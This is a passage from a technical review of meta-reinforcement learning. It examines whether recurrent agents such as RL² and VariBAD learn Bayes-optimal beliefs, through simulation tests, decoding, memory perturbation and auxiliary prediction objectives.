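A recurrent network with fixed weights is a state machine, and so is the Bayesian agent. Mikulik and colleagues compare them using simulation, a concept from theoretical computer science. Suppose N and M are deterministic state machines that accept the same inputs. M simulates N if some function φ maps each state of N to a state of M and satisfies two conditions.

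- The updates agree. If an input takes N from state s to state s′, the same input takes M from φ(s) to φ(s′).
- The outputs agree. For any state s and any input, N's output from s is the same as M's output from φ(s).

Two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other. Simulation in only one direction is a weaker result. A machine that counts heads and tails simulates one that stores every toss in order, because φ only has to count the entries in the list. But the storing machine doesn't simulate the counting machine. After heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, the counting machine is in the same state, (2,1), while the storing machine is in two different states, and φ can't send (2,1) to both.

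A trained network has continuous activations, so its states never match exactly. Mikulik and colleagues therefore measure how nearly the conditions hold:

1. Give both machines the same inputs and record their states at each step. On a bandit, the trained network chooses the arms, and the Bayesian agent receives the same actions and rewards.
2. Reduce the network's state to the few directions in which it varies most, using as many directions as the Bayesian agent's summary has numbers (two to four).
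3. Train a small separate network on 500 trials to act as φ, predicting one machine's state from the other's.
4. On 500 new trials, measure the state error, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted state and the real one.
5. Put the predicted state into the receiving machine and measure the output error, which is the difference between its output and the original machine's. For bandits, compare expected rewards instead of action probabilities, because several policies can be equally good.
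6. Do the same in the opposite direction.

The next table applies the idea to four imaginary networks on the coin problem.

| What the network's memory holds | State error, network to counts | State error, counts to network | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counts, in some form | low | low | optimal |
| Every toss in order, with a trained output | low | high | optimal |
| Every toss in order, with an untrained output | low | high | wrong |
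| Nothing, because the state never changes | high | zero | wrong |

Decoding the counts from the activations tests only the second column, and three of the four networks pass. Predicting the activations from the counts is also not enough by itself, since the network with no memory passes perfectly. Only the first network has low state errors in both directions and makes the right predictions.

### Fourteen tasks with a known solution

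Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTM agents on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each with trials of 20 steps. In the prediction tasks, the network gave probabilities for the next observation, which came from a biased coin, a three-way choice, or a normal or exponential distribution with unknown parameters. Two bandits gave rewards of 1 or 0, and the other two drew rewards from normal distributions. The networks had 32 units for prediction and 256 for the bandits, and each task had ten training runs.

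The trained agents behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayesian agents. In the example trials plotted by Mikulik and colleagues, the two still matched at step 30, although training episodes lasted only 20 steps. On the bandits, however, the Bayesian agent followed the Gittins index, so the best possible score for 20 pulls could be slightly higher than the score the networks matched.

The ten runs began with different random weights and behaved differently early in training, but then converged on the Bayesian agent's behaviour. They learned some parts of the trial before others. Mikulik and colleagues conclude that the Bayes-optimal policy is a fixed point of training, meaning a policy that training no longer changes after reaching it. Their evidence is that the runs came close to this policy and stayed there, on tasks simple enough for every run to succeed.

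Mikulik and colleagues also replaced the LSTM with networks that had no recurrent memory and received only a window of recent steps. Short windows greatly reduced performance. On some tasks, a window as long as the trial recovered almost all of the lost performance, but on others performance levelled off below the LSTM's. The tasks therefore require an agent to combine evidence from many steps.

In the structural comparison by Mikulik and colleagues, the Bayesian machine simulated the trained networks well, with low state and output errors. The networks did not always simulate the Bayesian machine, and the outputs were sometimes clearly different when Bayesian states were mapped into the network.

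They suspect that the networks, like the storing machine, keep more than the minimal statistics and may end up in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. Both sequences have the counts (2,1), so the map from counts to activations has to send them to a single point. The point with the smallest squared error is the average of the network's states for the different orders, and the network may never have been in that state. Its output from there can be wrong even if its output from each of the real states is right.

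The second step of the procedure may add to this error. The retained directions account for 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks' states. When Mikulik and colleagues put a mapped state into a network, they set all the other directions to their averages, so anything the network stored in them was lost. In untrained networks, the same number of directions accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation, so the small number of directions is not a result of training.

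### What an untrained network already holds

On the bandits, the state error was often about as low before training as after it. An untrained network hasn't learned to track beliefs about the arms, so the low error must have another cause. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a reservoir effect, in which a large recurrent network with random weights tends to map each input history to its own hidden state, which amounts to storing the full history.

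A single hidden number is enough to show the principle. Let x be 1 for heads and −1 for tails, start from h = 0, and at each toss compute

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ / 3 + xₜ.

Nobody trained this rule, and it has nothing to do with estimating a probability.

| Tosses | Heads, tails | Final value of h |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads, tails | 2, 1 | −0.56 |
| heads, tails, heads | 2, 1 | 0.78 |
| tails, heads, heads | 2, 1 | 1.22 |
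| tails, tails, heads | 1, 2 | 0.56 |

Every sequence ends at a different value of h, so a decoder flexible enough to treat each value separately could recover the counts without error, but the counting would happen in the decoder rather than the network. A linear decoder would fail here because the first sequence has more heads than the last but a lower value of h. Restricting the decoder to linear functions is therefore a partial safeguard, though a weaker one for networks with hundreds of units, where a linear decoder can combine many signals.

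The example also shows a limit of the reservoir effect. Each new toss divides the contribution of earlier tosses to h by three, so after 20 tosses the first one contributes less than a billionth. Finding a belief in an untrained network should therefore be harder when the relevant evidence is old.

### Decoding beliefs from other recurrent agents

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured how much information a network's hidden state contains about the belief. They trained their networks with Q-learning rather than RL². In Q-learning, the network estimates the future reward of each available action and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. They measured the information as mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and used a second neural network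 to estimate a lower bound on it. Unlike state-machine simulation, mutual information does not show whether the two systems update their states in the same way.

In one of their tasks, the T-maze, the agent sees a sign at the start of a corridor and must recall it at the far end to turn towards a treasure. They trained five kinds of recurrent network, four times each. Return and mutual information rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82 in a corridor of length 50. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits of mutual information out of a possible 6.67, and no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return.

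Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy requires a minimum amount of information about the belief, but the task itself requires much less. In this maze, the agent can walk right until it sees the junction, so it has to remember only the sign, which is one bit. Most of the 6.67 bits describe the agent's position in the corridor. The network likely stores the position because Q-learning trains it to estimate discounted future reward, which depends on the distance to the treasure. The minimum therefore probably depends more on the training method than on what the agent needs to choose well.

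Some of the rise in information might also come from the agent's changing behaviour, because a better policy produces different histories to decode. To check this, Lambrechts and colleagues also measured the information on histories from partly and fully random policies. The information still rose during training, although it was lower when the actions were noisier.

Their best evidence that the hidden state is more than a simple record of the history comes from adding variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, and giving the agent noisy observations of them. Over training, the hidden state's information about these variables fell while its information about the relevant ones rose, and both trends continued long after the agent had reached the optimal policy. Training evidently reorganised the memory in favour of relevant evidence, but it did not remove the rest. With four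 irrelevant variables in the T-maze, the hidden state still held more bits about them than about the maze.

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, included untrained networks in every comparison. Their networks learned only to predict future reward in a simulated conditioning task, and made no choices. An odour signals that a reward will follow 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, but in the second version of the task, 10% of the rewards never come. The belief is a distribution over 25 possible states, most of which describe how much time has passed.

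A linear decoder explained 61% of the variance in the beliefs in the first version and 67% in the second, averaged over 12 trained networks with 50 units each. For untrained networks it explained 38% and 41%, so more than half of the explained variance required no training. Hennig and colleagues then fixed the recurrent weights at random values and trained only the final layer. When the random weights were suitably scaled, these networks predicted reward almost as well as fully trained ones, and a linear decoder could also read beliefs from them.

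In this task, an ideal observer waits up to 14 time steps for the reward after an odour, and 10 steps after a reward before another odour is possible. Its belief therefore takes longer to return to its resting state after an odour than after a reward. Activity in every fully trained network also took longer to return to rest after an odour, but activity in the untrained networks did not. In another version of the task, the reward was either small or large for five deliveries in a row. The example network that Hennig and colleagues examined settled in a different resting state for each size. The two states merged if the network went without input for longer than any gap in training, so its memory of the reward size lasted only as long as training had required.

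Hennig and colleagues also found that networks with only two hidden units could predict reward accurately, although a linear decoder recovered much less of the belief from them than from larger networks. A decodable belief is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good task performance, since an untrained network can have one without being able to do the task.

### Optimal returns without a compact belief

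Researchers have since applied the simulation test to tasks beyond simple bandits and to agents trained on more than reward. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, by Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, compares RL² with a network that also learns to predict what will happen next. Both networks have a recurrent layer of 256 units, followed by a narrow bottleneck layer that feeds the part that chooses actions. In RL², all of these parts are trained on reward alone.

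In the predictive agent, the bottleneck describes a probability distribution over a hidden variable mₜ. From mₜ and the chosen action, two small networks predict the next observation and the next reward. Writing τₜ for the history up to step t and q for the distribution in the bottleneck, the recurrent part learns to maximise, at each step,

log p(oₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ) + log p(rₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ) − β · KL[ q(mₜ | τₜ) ‖ q(mₜ₋₁ | τₜ₋₁) ],

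with β = 0.01. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the previous one. The network therefore pays a small price for changing its belief and recovers it only if the change improves the predictions. Reward trains only the policy, which reads the bottleneck, and does not affect the recurrent part. VariBAD separates the two kinds of training in a similar way.

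Kuo and colleagues tested both agents on six kinds of task, chosen so that they could compute the belief and the optimal policy:

- The ordinary two-armed bandit, with trials of 40 pulls.
- A dynamic bandit, in which each arm switches at random between a better and a worse payout probability over 300 pulls.
- The Tiger task, in which one door hides a tiger (−100) and the other a treasure (10). For a cost of 1, the agent can listen, which indicates the right side with probability 0.8, or 0.7 in a harder version.
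- A dynamic Tiger task, in which the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step.
- An eleven-armed "oracle" bandit with six pulls, modelled on the informative-arm bandit of Wang and colleagues.
- A cart on a track, which has to find out from noisy rewards which of two points is its goal.

In the Tiger task, the number of sounds the agent needs to hear before opening a door depends on how accurate those sounds are. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than 91% sure the treasure is behind it. At an accuracy of 0.8, hearing the tiger once leaves the agent 80% sure, and two matching sounds leave it 94% sure. At 0.7, it takes three matching sounds to reach 93%. When the tiger can move, old sounds also become less informative, so the agent can't simply add up the evidence.

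Kuo and colleagues ran the simulation test on inputs generated by the Bayes-optimal agent, whereas Mikulik and colleagues used the trained network's own choices. The table shows the state errors, in hundredths, for predicting the bottleneck's activations from the Bayesian belief.

| Task | Did RL² come close to the optimal return? | State error, RL² | State error, predictive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
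| Two-armed bandit | yes | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Dynamic bandit, identical arms | yes | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Tiger, accuracy 0.8 | yes | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| Tiger, accuracy 0.7 | yes | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Dynamic Tiger, accuracy 0.8 | yes | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Dynamic Tiger, accuracy 0.7 | no | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Oracle bandit | no | 51.3 | 2.3 |
| Cart | yes | 30.5 | 13.2 |

RL² often reached the optimal return without a compact belief, as the theory allows. The predictive agent did so with a bottleneck closer to the Bayesian belief, and it also came close to the optimum on the two tasks where RL² failed. Bottleneck size can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both agents.

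Squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so these errors are directly comparable between two networks only if their activations have similar ranges. The compact belief was also confined to the bottleneck. In the recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next, the error on the two-armed bandit was 21.4 for the predictive agent and 11.4 for RL². Learning to predict thus gave the policy a compact belief as input, but the recurrent layer still kept much more information than the belief.

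### Which part of the training matters

Kuo and colleagues removed parts of the predictive agent's training to see which of them produced the compact belief. Without the KL term, the bottleneck moved further from the Bayesian belief on most tasks, although it moved slightly closer on the dynamic bandit. The damage was greatest on the oracle bandit, where the error for predicting the belief from the bottleneck rose from 0.1 to 24.4. The error for predicting the bottleneck from the belief rose only from 2.3 to 2.6, so measuring that direction alone would have missed the failure. This resembles the imaginary network with no memory, whose state is easy to predict because it contains little.

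The other ablation trained the recurrent part on reward in addition to the predictions. This slightly lowered the errors on the two-armed bandit but did not improve them in general. Kuo and colleagues conclude that prediction is mainly responsible for the compact belief. The ablations only partly support this, because neither tested an RL² agent with the KL term but without the predictions.

On the oracle bandit, bottleneck layers of one or two units were too small to learn the task well, but larger ones, up to 32 units, gave similarly low errors.

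A closer match with the Bayesian belief might also help an agent on tasks it wasn't trained on. To test this, Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on the dynamic Tiger task with an accuracy of 0.7 and tested them, without further training, at 0.8. The predictive agent earned −15.94 on average (standard error 3.82), and RL² earned −25.56 (standard error 1.80).

An agent can get about the same score as the higher one, which Kuo and colleagues describe as near-optimal, by never opening a door. Listening at every step gives a reward of −1 each time, for a discounted total of −15.7 over 30 steps and −17.4 over 40, the shortest and longest trials they used. If the reported scores are discounted in the same way, RL² lost reward mainly by opening doors when it should have kept listening. In that case, the result is good evidence that the predictive agent was better at judging when not to open a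 door, but weaker evidence that it tracked the tiger's location precisely.

In the second transfer test, both agents first learned the oracle bandit with the good arm always among arms 1 to 5, then continued training on versions with the good arm among arms 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new versions significantly faster. The test measures how well the earlier training prepares the weights for more training, which is different from adapting through hidden state.

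### Two versions of the informative arm

Kuo and colleagues' RL² agent failed on the oracle bandit, which is puzzling because Wang and colleagues' agent solved almost the same task in 2016. The RL² agent learned to explore correctly by pulling the informative arm first, but then it did not consistently choose the arm that the payout had identified.

The form of the reward input is the most likely reason. Wang and colleagues gave their network a separate input for each possible payout, so it could learn a separate connection from each payout to the matching arm. Kuo and colleagues fed in the reward as a single number, so their network had to divide the range from 0.1 to 1 into ten narrow bands and associate each with a different arm, while the same input also carried rewards as large as 5.

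The predictive agent solved the task despite also receiving the single number. Its training signal was more direct than RL²'s. Predicting the next reward requires working out whether the chosen arm is the good one, so the network learns something from every pull about the link between the first payout and the arms, even when the policy chooses badly. In RL², the network has to learn the same link from whether its choices earned more than expected.

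Other differences could have contributed. Wang and colleagues used an LSTM instead of a simple recurrent network and gave it the step number. They trained on five pulls with a discount factor of 0.8, while Kuo and colleagues used six pulls and 0.95. Wang and colleagues also reduced the bonus for random actions to zero over training, while Kuo and colleagues list a single bonus setting for each run. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Running Kuo and colleagues' RL² agent with a separate input for each payout would show whether it couldn't form a belief or only had trouble reading the payout number.

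## Perturbing and tracing the hidden state

A decoder can find information that the network never uses, as it did when it recovered beliefs from the hidden states of untrained networks. To learn whether behaviour depends on the hidden state, researchers have to change it and see what the agent does next. The largest system they have tested this way is a robot hand.

### Erasing a robot hand's memory

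In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained an LSTM policy to manipulate a Rubik's cube with one five-fingered hand. A conventional program worked out which moves would solve the puzzle, so the policy only had to carry them out. They trained the policy entirely in simulation, keeping the job the same but varying the physics, including the cube's size and mass and the strength of gravity. The range of variation widened as the policy improved. Each task in the distribution was therefore the same job under different physics, and learning within a trial meant adjusting to the current physics.

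Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the goal was 50 flips in a row (a flip brings a different face to the top). Without interference, the first flip took longest, and the average time per flip settled at about 4 seconds, about 1.6 seconds less than the first. In other trials, the researchers made one of three changes after the 10th flip and again after the 30th.

| Change | What they left alone | Effect |
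|---|---|---|
| Erase the hidden state | The physics and the position of the cube | Flips slowed, then sped up again. Failures stayed near zero. |
| Draw new physics | The hidden state and the position of the cube | Flips slowed, then sped up again. Failures were more common than after erasing the memory. |
| Disable a random joint | The hidden state and the rest of the physics | Failures jumped, then gradually declined. |

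Erasing the memory slowed the flips, but they were still much faster than at the start of the trial. Akkaya and colleagues explain that the hand already held the cube in a good position by then. Part of the 1.6-second gain must therefore come from a better grip, and the rest from what the policy had learned about the physics.

After new physics are drawn, the policy's memory still reflects the old physics. The new values come from the same ranges as the old ones, so they are no harder on average. A policy that remembered nothing would therefore have little reason to slow down, although a sudden change in the cube's size could also disturb the grip directly. The extra failures suggest that wrong information did more harm than none, and Akkaya and colleagues likewise suspect that the policy kept making movements suited to the old physics.

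The timing results include only trials that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise the hardest worlds would drop out early, and the average would improve even for a policy that learned nothing. The failure rates do not have this safeguard. If some joints matter more than others, trials that lose an important joint will tend to fail first, so some of the decline in failures after a joint breaks could come from easier trials remaining rather than from learning.

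Policies controlling a hand with a joint broken from the start also got faster over the 50 flips, though they never matched policies with an intact hand. When the joint broke after the 10th flip, policies never quite caught up with those that had started with the damage. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the hidden state may have become less adjustable by then, or that the policies that started with the damage may simply have had ten more flips to learn about it.

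### What the hand's memory held

Akkaya and colleagues also trained small networks to predict, from the LSTM's state, whether a given physical quantity was above or below its average. Accuracy was close to chance at the first step. It later rose above 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for its mass. A second policy, which turned a plain block to a requested orientation, stored more information about mass. The researchers suggest that it needed this information because it tossed the block around, while the cube policy moved more carefully.

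Akkaya and colleagues then divided the range of cube sizes into eight equal bins, so a uniform guess has an uncertainty of 3 bits. Within 5 seconds, the decoder's uncertainty fell to about 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely bins. The first flip takes 5 to 6 seconds, so the policy acquired most of this information before its flips sped up. They conclude that the policy stores only as much information as it needs to act optimally. But the observations may be too noisy for a finer estimate, or the decoder may miss some of what the hidden state contains.

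Policies trained on a wider range of physics held more information. On the block task, accuracy in predicting size after 4.8 seconds rose from 68% for the policy with the narrowest range to 83% for the policy with the widest. The policies with wider ranges had generally trained longer and handled the block better, so their histories may have contained more evidence about its size. The analysis did not include an untrained network for comparison.

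The erasure experiment shows that the policy uses something in its memory, and the decoder shows that the memory contains the size of the cube. Together, they don't show that the policy uses the stored size. Showing this would require an edit that changes only the stored size.

### An agent that is told the task

In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) approach this question by building a second agent. They treat a task family as a POMDP and propose that the LSTM computes the belief state, which the output layer uses to pick an action.

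Alver and Precup compare RL² with an agent they call RL¹, which loses its hidden state after each episode. From the second episode on, RL¹ instead receives the identity of the task as an input. They argue that if RL¹ learns and behaves as RL² does, the information RL² carries between episodes must be a belief about the task.

They tried this in two environments with two tasks each. One was a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' linked bandit, in which one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. Both agents guessed on the first of ten pulls and chose correctly afterwards, for an average total reward of 9.5. The other was a corridor with a goal at either the left or right end. Both agents searched for the goal in the first episode and went straight to it in the second.

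This is weak evidence about the hidden state, because the experiment never changes or examines the RL² agent's memory. It shows that knowing the task is enough to earn the score, but an agent that stored every step would earn the same score. The tasks also need very little memory. On the bandit, the network receives its last action and reward as inputs, and these always identify the good arm. In the corridor, an agent can follow a simple rule of keeping the same direction and turning round at an end without a goal. If the last action is still available as an input when the second episode begins, this rule takes the agent straight to the goal without memory.

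Alver and Precup use their account to explain several failures of RL². For example, a simulated robot trained to run forwards can't run backwards at test, which they attribute to a state estimator that has never had to represent that task. The poor scores of frozen agents outside their training family fit this explanation. Alver and Precup's explanation of failures with sparse rewards is less convincing. They say the agent can't update its belief when it receives no reward, but a missing reward is also evidence. Reaching the empty end of their corridor shows that the goal is at the other end. A more likely cause is that sparse rewards give the outer loop too little signal to train a good estimator.

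### Loops in the hidden state

Another way to study the memory is to treat it as a moving point and follow its path. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with agents that had already worked out their current task. One group of agents navigated random 10 × 10 mazes while seeing only the 3 × 3 cells around them. Another played games from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. The study covered three kinds of recurrent network and two training methods, and the agents kept their memory between episodes. Unlike standard RL² agents, the maze agents were scored in training only on the length of the last path in the trial, so exploring early did not lower their score.

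Once an agent found a good path, it repeated that path in every episode. Its hidden state then followed a loop, returning to almost exactly the same point after each episode. Different mazes or levels produced loops of different shapes.

Li and colleagues argue that these are limit cycles, which are closed paths that nearby trajectories converge to. They added random noise to the hidden state at one step, and the state usually left its loop briefly and came back. They also ran pairs of copies that began with a tiny difference δ and averaged

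log(δₜ₊₁ / δₜ)

over 1,000 steps. A negative average means that the copies are converging. It was negative for trained agents and positive for untrained ones. Two games, Bossfight and Bigfish, were exceptions, because the state could wander for a long time after the noise. These games are full of moving enemies or fish, so the agent rarely sees the same sequence twice.

The loops alone are weak evidence about how the agent learns. An agent that repeats a path sees the same observations in the same order, and if the effect of the network's starting state gradually fades, its hidden state will settle into a matching cycle. An exact Bayesian learner's state would also loop once it had identified the maze, because its belief would stay constant while its position repeated.

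The arrangement of the loops is more informative, because it resembles the arrangement of the agents' paths. Li and colleagues measured the distances between pairs of paths and between the centres of the corresponding loops. These distances had a correlation of 0.95 for one set of maze agents, and 0.85 and 0.75 for two sets of agents playing the game Jumper. Agents that take similar paths therefore tend to have similar hidden states.

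They then tested whether this arrangement affects behaviour. They took the hidden state of a maze agent that had settled on its best path and used it as the agent's memory at the start of an episode. In some runs, they first replaced part of it with random values, choosing the directions that correlated most strongly with the shape of the path.

| Memory at the start | Typical number of steps to settle on the best path |
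|---|---|
| Blank | about 250 |
| The complete saved state | about 50 |
| Path-related directions saved, all others random | about 50 |
| Path-related directions random, all others saved | about 250 |

This experiment gives better evidence than decoding does that the agent acts on the information it stores. The network, weights and task were the same in all four rows, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers scrambled only the directions related to the path. However, the experiment covers only one kind of network on small mazes, and only what the memory holds after learning. Li and colleagues leave for future work how rewards move the hidden state from its starting point to a loop, which is the process by which the agent learns.

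### The course of learning within a trial

Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, tracked how an LSTM learns within a trial, mainly on prediction problems. The network received a two-dimensional vector x and had to predict the vector y = Wx plus a little noise. The matrix W was new in each trial of 20 examples, and the correct answers arrived one step late, as in Hochreiter and colleagues' experiments. To measure what the network had learned by a given step, Rabinowitz copied it at that step, gave the copy 100 test inputs, and calculated the matrix that best matched its answers. This method reads the memory through the network's own output, so it can't detect information that the network is unable to use.

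He compared the trained LSTM with an ordinary two-layer network that learned a single W by gradient descent. Earlier theory shows that such a network learns the strong relationships in W before the weak ones. A simplified case shows why. Suppose the network has to learn two separate slopes, y₁ = 2x₁ and y₂ = 0.2x₂, and represents each slope as the product of two weights, one from each layer. If the two weights are equal and the inputs have an average square of 1, gradient descent changes the estimate p of a true slope s at the rate

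dp/dt = 2p(s − p).

Each estimate changes at a rate that depends on its current value and the remaining error, so a small slope is learned slowly at first. If both estimates begin at 0.001, the estimate for a slope of 0.2 takes about seven times as long to reach half its true value as the estimate for a slope of 2. If we ignore noise, however, one example is enough to find both slopes by dividing each output by its input, and the number of examples needed does not depend on the size of the slope.

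The LSTM behaved more like the learner that divides. When Rabinowitz made a relationship in W 50 times weaker, the gradient-trained network took about 9 times as long to learn it, while the LSTM took 1.05 times as long. Exact Bayesian regression with the correct prior also learned all the relationships at about the same rate. The same LSTM trained by gradient descent on a single fixed W learned the strong relationships first, so the difference did not come from the LSTM's design.

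Gradient descent therefore produced a learning algorithm that doesn't share its biases. The outer loop adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error over 20 examples of a new problem. The best way to do that is to learn as much as possible from each example, and nothing in the objective requires the hidden state to change the way weights do under gradient descent. Gradient descent's bias toward strong relationships affects the ordinary network's weights as it learns one W, which is a different problem from learning to estimate any W.

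Rabinowitz found the same contrast in a reinforcement learning task closer to RL². In each trial, the agent saw one of five signals at each step and had to learn which of five actions was right for each signal. The right action was rewarded 80% of the time and the others 20%. An ordinary policy-gradient learner took about 400 times as long to learn the fifth signal as the first. Once it favored an action for one signal, it tended to choose that action for the others too, so it gathered little evidence about the alternatives. An LSTM trained across many such tasks took only 4.3 times as long to learn the fifth signal as the first, close to the 3.9 times for agents with a separate LSTM for each signal. The outer loop that trained these LSTMs also used a policy-gradient method.

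The learning algorithm inside the LSTM also changed during outer-loop training. On the signal task, the LSTM at first had the same interference problem as the ordinary learner and gradually overcame it. On linear regression, a partly trained LSTM was better at weak relationships than at strong ones, while the ordinary network was better at strong ones. An agent can thus learn within a trial differently early in training than at the end, and there is no general rule for how the two differ.

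The regression LSTM also increasingly underestimated relationships stronger than those in about 95% of its training problems. Training on larger matrices raised this limit, and Rabinowitz suggests that the LSTM's units may have saturated. Exact Bayesian regression would not fail this way, because its prior gives some probability to matrices of any size and, with noise this small, a few examples would correct its estimate. The LSTM therefore matched Bayesian regression only on problems of ordinary size.

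### States that the agent would never reach

Experiments that alter the memory can put the network in a state it would never reach by itself, a problem that tracing does not have. Li and colleagues ran into this when they started a maze agent from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed each copy the observations from a real path. Many copies settled into stable loops in which their actions didn't match the path. Li and colleagues call these loops "ghost orbits". They can't last in a real maze, because the wrong actions would take the agent off the path and change what it sees.

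An agent that does badly after a random edit may have lost information it needed, or it may be in a state its training never prepared it for. In the maze experiment, lost information is the more likely explanation. Agents with scrambled path directions took about as long as agents with a blank memory, which suggests they went back to exploring.

Copying a whole hidden state from one task into another would avoid artificial states, since the network would have reached the copied state by itself. The robot hand experiment came close to this when it changed the physics, pairing a memory formed in one world with a different world. But nobody can compute the exact belief for a robot hand, so there is no standard for how quickly the policy should have recovered. For a bandit, the exact solution provides that standard. If an agent's memory came from a trial in which arm A won eight times out of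 ten, and arm A now never wins, the solution would show when a Bayes-optimal agent should abandon A. An agent that switched much earlier or later would be using its memory differently, even if its usual scores were close to optimal. None of these four studies made that comparison.

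## Experiments that add a belief or exploration objective

An RL² agent has to learn from reward alone what to look for, what to store and how to use it. Reward can be a weak signal for learning these together, because exploration raises reward only if the agent can already use what it finds, and the agent learns to use information only if it has found some. Several groups have therefore added a second training signal and compared the result with plain RL². Some of these signals train the memory to represent the task, and others change how the agent gets credit for exploring.

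### A circular learning problem

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in learning to explore. For a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, finding the ingredients brings no reward until it can cook, and it can't learn to cook until it finds the ingredients.

They also analyse a much smaller case, a bandit with two steps per trial. The first step is for exploring and gives no reward, but one of its actions reveals which problem the agent is in. On the second step, one action gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and the rewarded action depends on the problem. With eight actions and eight equally likely problems, each with a different rewarded action, an agent that takes the revealing action and responds correctly earns 1 per trial. An agent without the information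 earns 1/8 on average.

Early in training, however, the agent picks its second action at random, so it earns 1/8 on average whatever it did first. The revealing action looks better only after the agent has learned how to respond to the eight possible results, and each result appears in only an eighth of the trials where it takes that action. If a few unlucky trials make the revealing action look worse than the others, the agent takes it less often and learns the responses more slowly. An agent that takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise would then take the revealing action about once in 80 trials.

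In the three-pull problem described earlier, an agent that never explored lost only 4% of the possible reward, so the weak pressure to explore was unsurprising. Here such an agent loses 87.5%, yet the early training signal is still close to zero. Wang and colleagues' agents did learn to pull the informative arm, so this difficulty can slow learning without preventing it.

### A memory trained to predict

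VariBAD, by Zintgraf and colleagues, trains the memory with a signal that doesn't depend on whether the agent acts well. A recurrent encoder reads the history and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over a small vector m (five numbers in most of their experiments) that represents the unknown task. The policy receives the current state along with this mean and variance, so its actions can depend on how uncertain the estimate is. A decoder network, used only during training, predicts the trial's rewards and state transitions from m.

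The complete objective is to maximise

E over tasks of [ J + λ · Σₜ ELBOₜ ],

where J is the expected reward over the trial, as in RL², and λ sets the weight of the second part. Writing τₜ for the history up to step t and q for the encoder's distribution,

The training objective at step t is ELBOₜ = E_{m∼q(m | τₜ)}[log p(whole trial | m)] − KL[q(m | τₜ) ‖ q(m | τₜ₋₁)], where q(m | τₜ) is the agent's belief about the latent task variable m given its history τₜ. The first term is higher when the belief better predicts the whole trial, including steps the agent has not yet seen. The second term penalizes changes in the belief from one step to the next.

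ELBO stands for evidence lower bound, so called because the expression can't exceed the log probability that the model gives to the trial. The first term is high when the decoder, given the current belief, assigns high probability to what happened. The second term penalizes changes to the belief. The belief starts each trial as a standard Gaussian.

Kuo and colleagues' predictive agent has a similar objective, but it predicts only the next step. VariBAD's decoder predicts the whole trial at every step, including parts the agent hasn't reached yet. In a grid with a hidden goal, it predicts the reward in cells the agent hasn't visited. If the goal is equally likely to be in any of 20 cells, the best prediction for each is a probability of 1/20, and each empty cell the agent visits should raise the probability for the rest, so the encoder gets a training signal even from steps without a reward.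 Zintgraf and colleagues plotted the decoder's predictions during test trials and found that the probabilities changed in this way.

In principle, the reward signal can also train VariBAD's encoder. Zintgraf and colleagues found this unnecessary in practice and trained the encoder and policy separately, which also avoided the need to balance the reward signal against the decoder's objective. Without the decoder and its objective, VariBAD reduces to RL², apart from the Gaussian form of the belief.

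VariBAD and RL² were each trained 20 times on the 5 × 5 hidden-goal grid described earlier, with four episodes per trial. VariBAD found the exact Bayes-optimal policy in 4 runs and RL² in none. The remaining runs of both methods came very close. Typically, the cells they left unsearched after the first episode did not all lie on one shortest path from the start, which made the search in the second episode less efficient. RL² had the larger recurrent layer, with 128 units against 64 in VariBAD's encoder, so its results are unlikely to be due to a smaller memory.

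The difference was larger when Zintgraf and colleagues ran the agents for six episodes. RL²'s return dropped after the fourth episode, the last one covered in training, while VariBAD's did not. They attributed the drop to instability in RL²'s hidden state. VariBAD's belief had already settled and did not change with more data.

On four simulated running tasks, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. VariBAD did better on one of them, in which a two-legged robot has to find out which way to run, and RL² generally learned more slowly and less steadily. On a task with an unknown target speed, RL² sometimes got worse from one episode to the next. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that a robot already running at the right speed can infer the task from its own velocity, so it doesn't need to remember it, but it loses that information when the next episode starts from a standstill.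 VariBAD's objective trains the encoder to keep the task in memory anyway. They also say the drop might come from details of their implementation, because another group had not seen it.

### Training on the answer

The designer of a task distribution usually knows which task each training trial came from. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term "task inference with privileged information" for methods that train a network to predict a known description of the task from the data collected so far. The information is privileged because the agent has it only during training.

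Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, built an agent with a separate belief network. The network predicts the task from the history, and its loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to the true task. A sufficiently flexible network learns the posterior over tasks, by the same reasoning that Ortega and colleagues applied to sequence prediction. Because the posterior given the history doesn't depend on which policy chose the actions, the belief network can also learn from trials that earlier versions of the agent produced.

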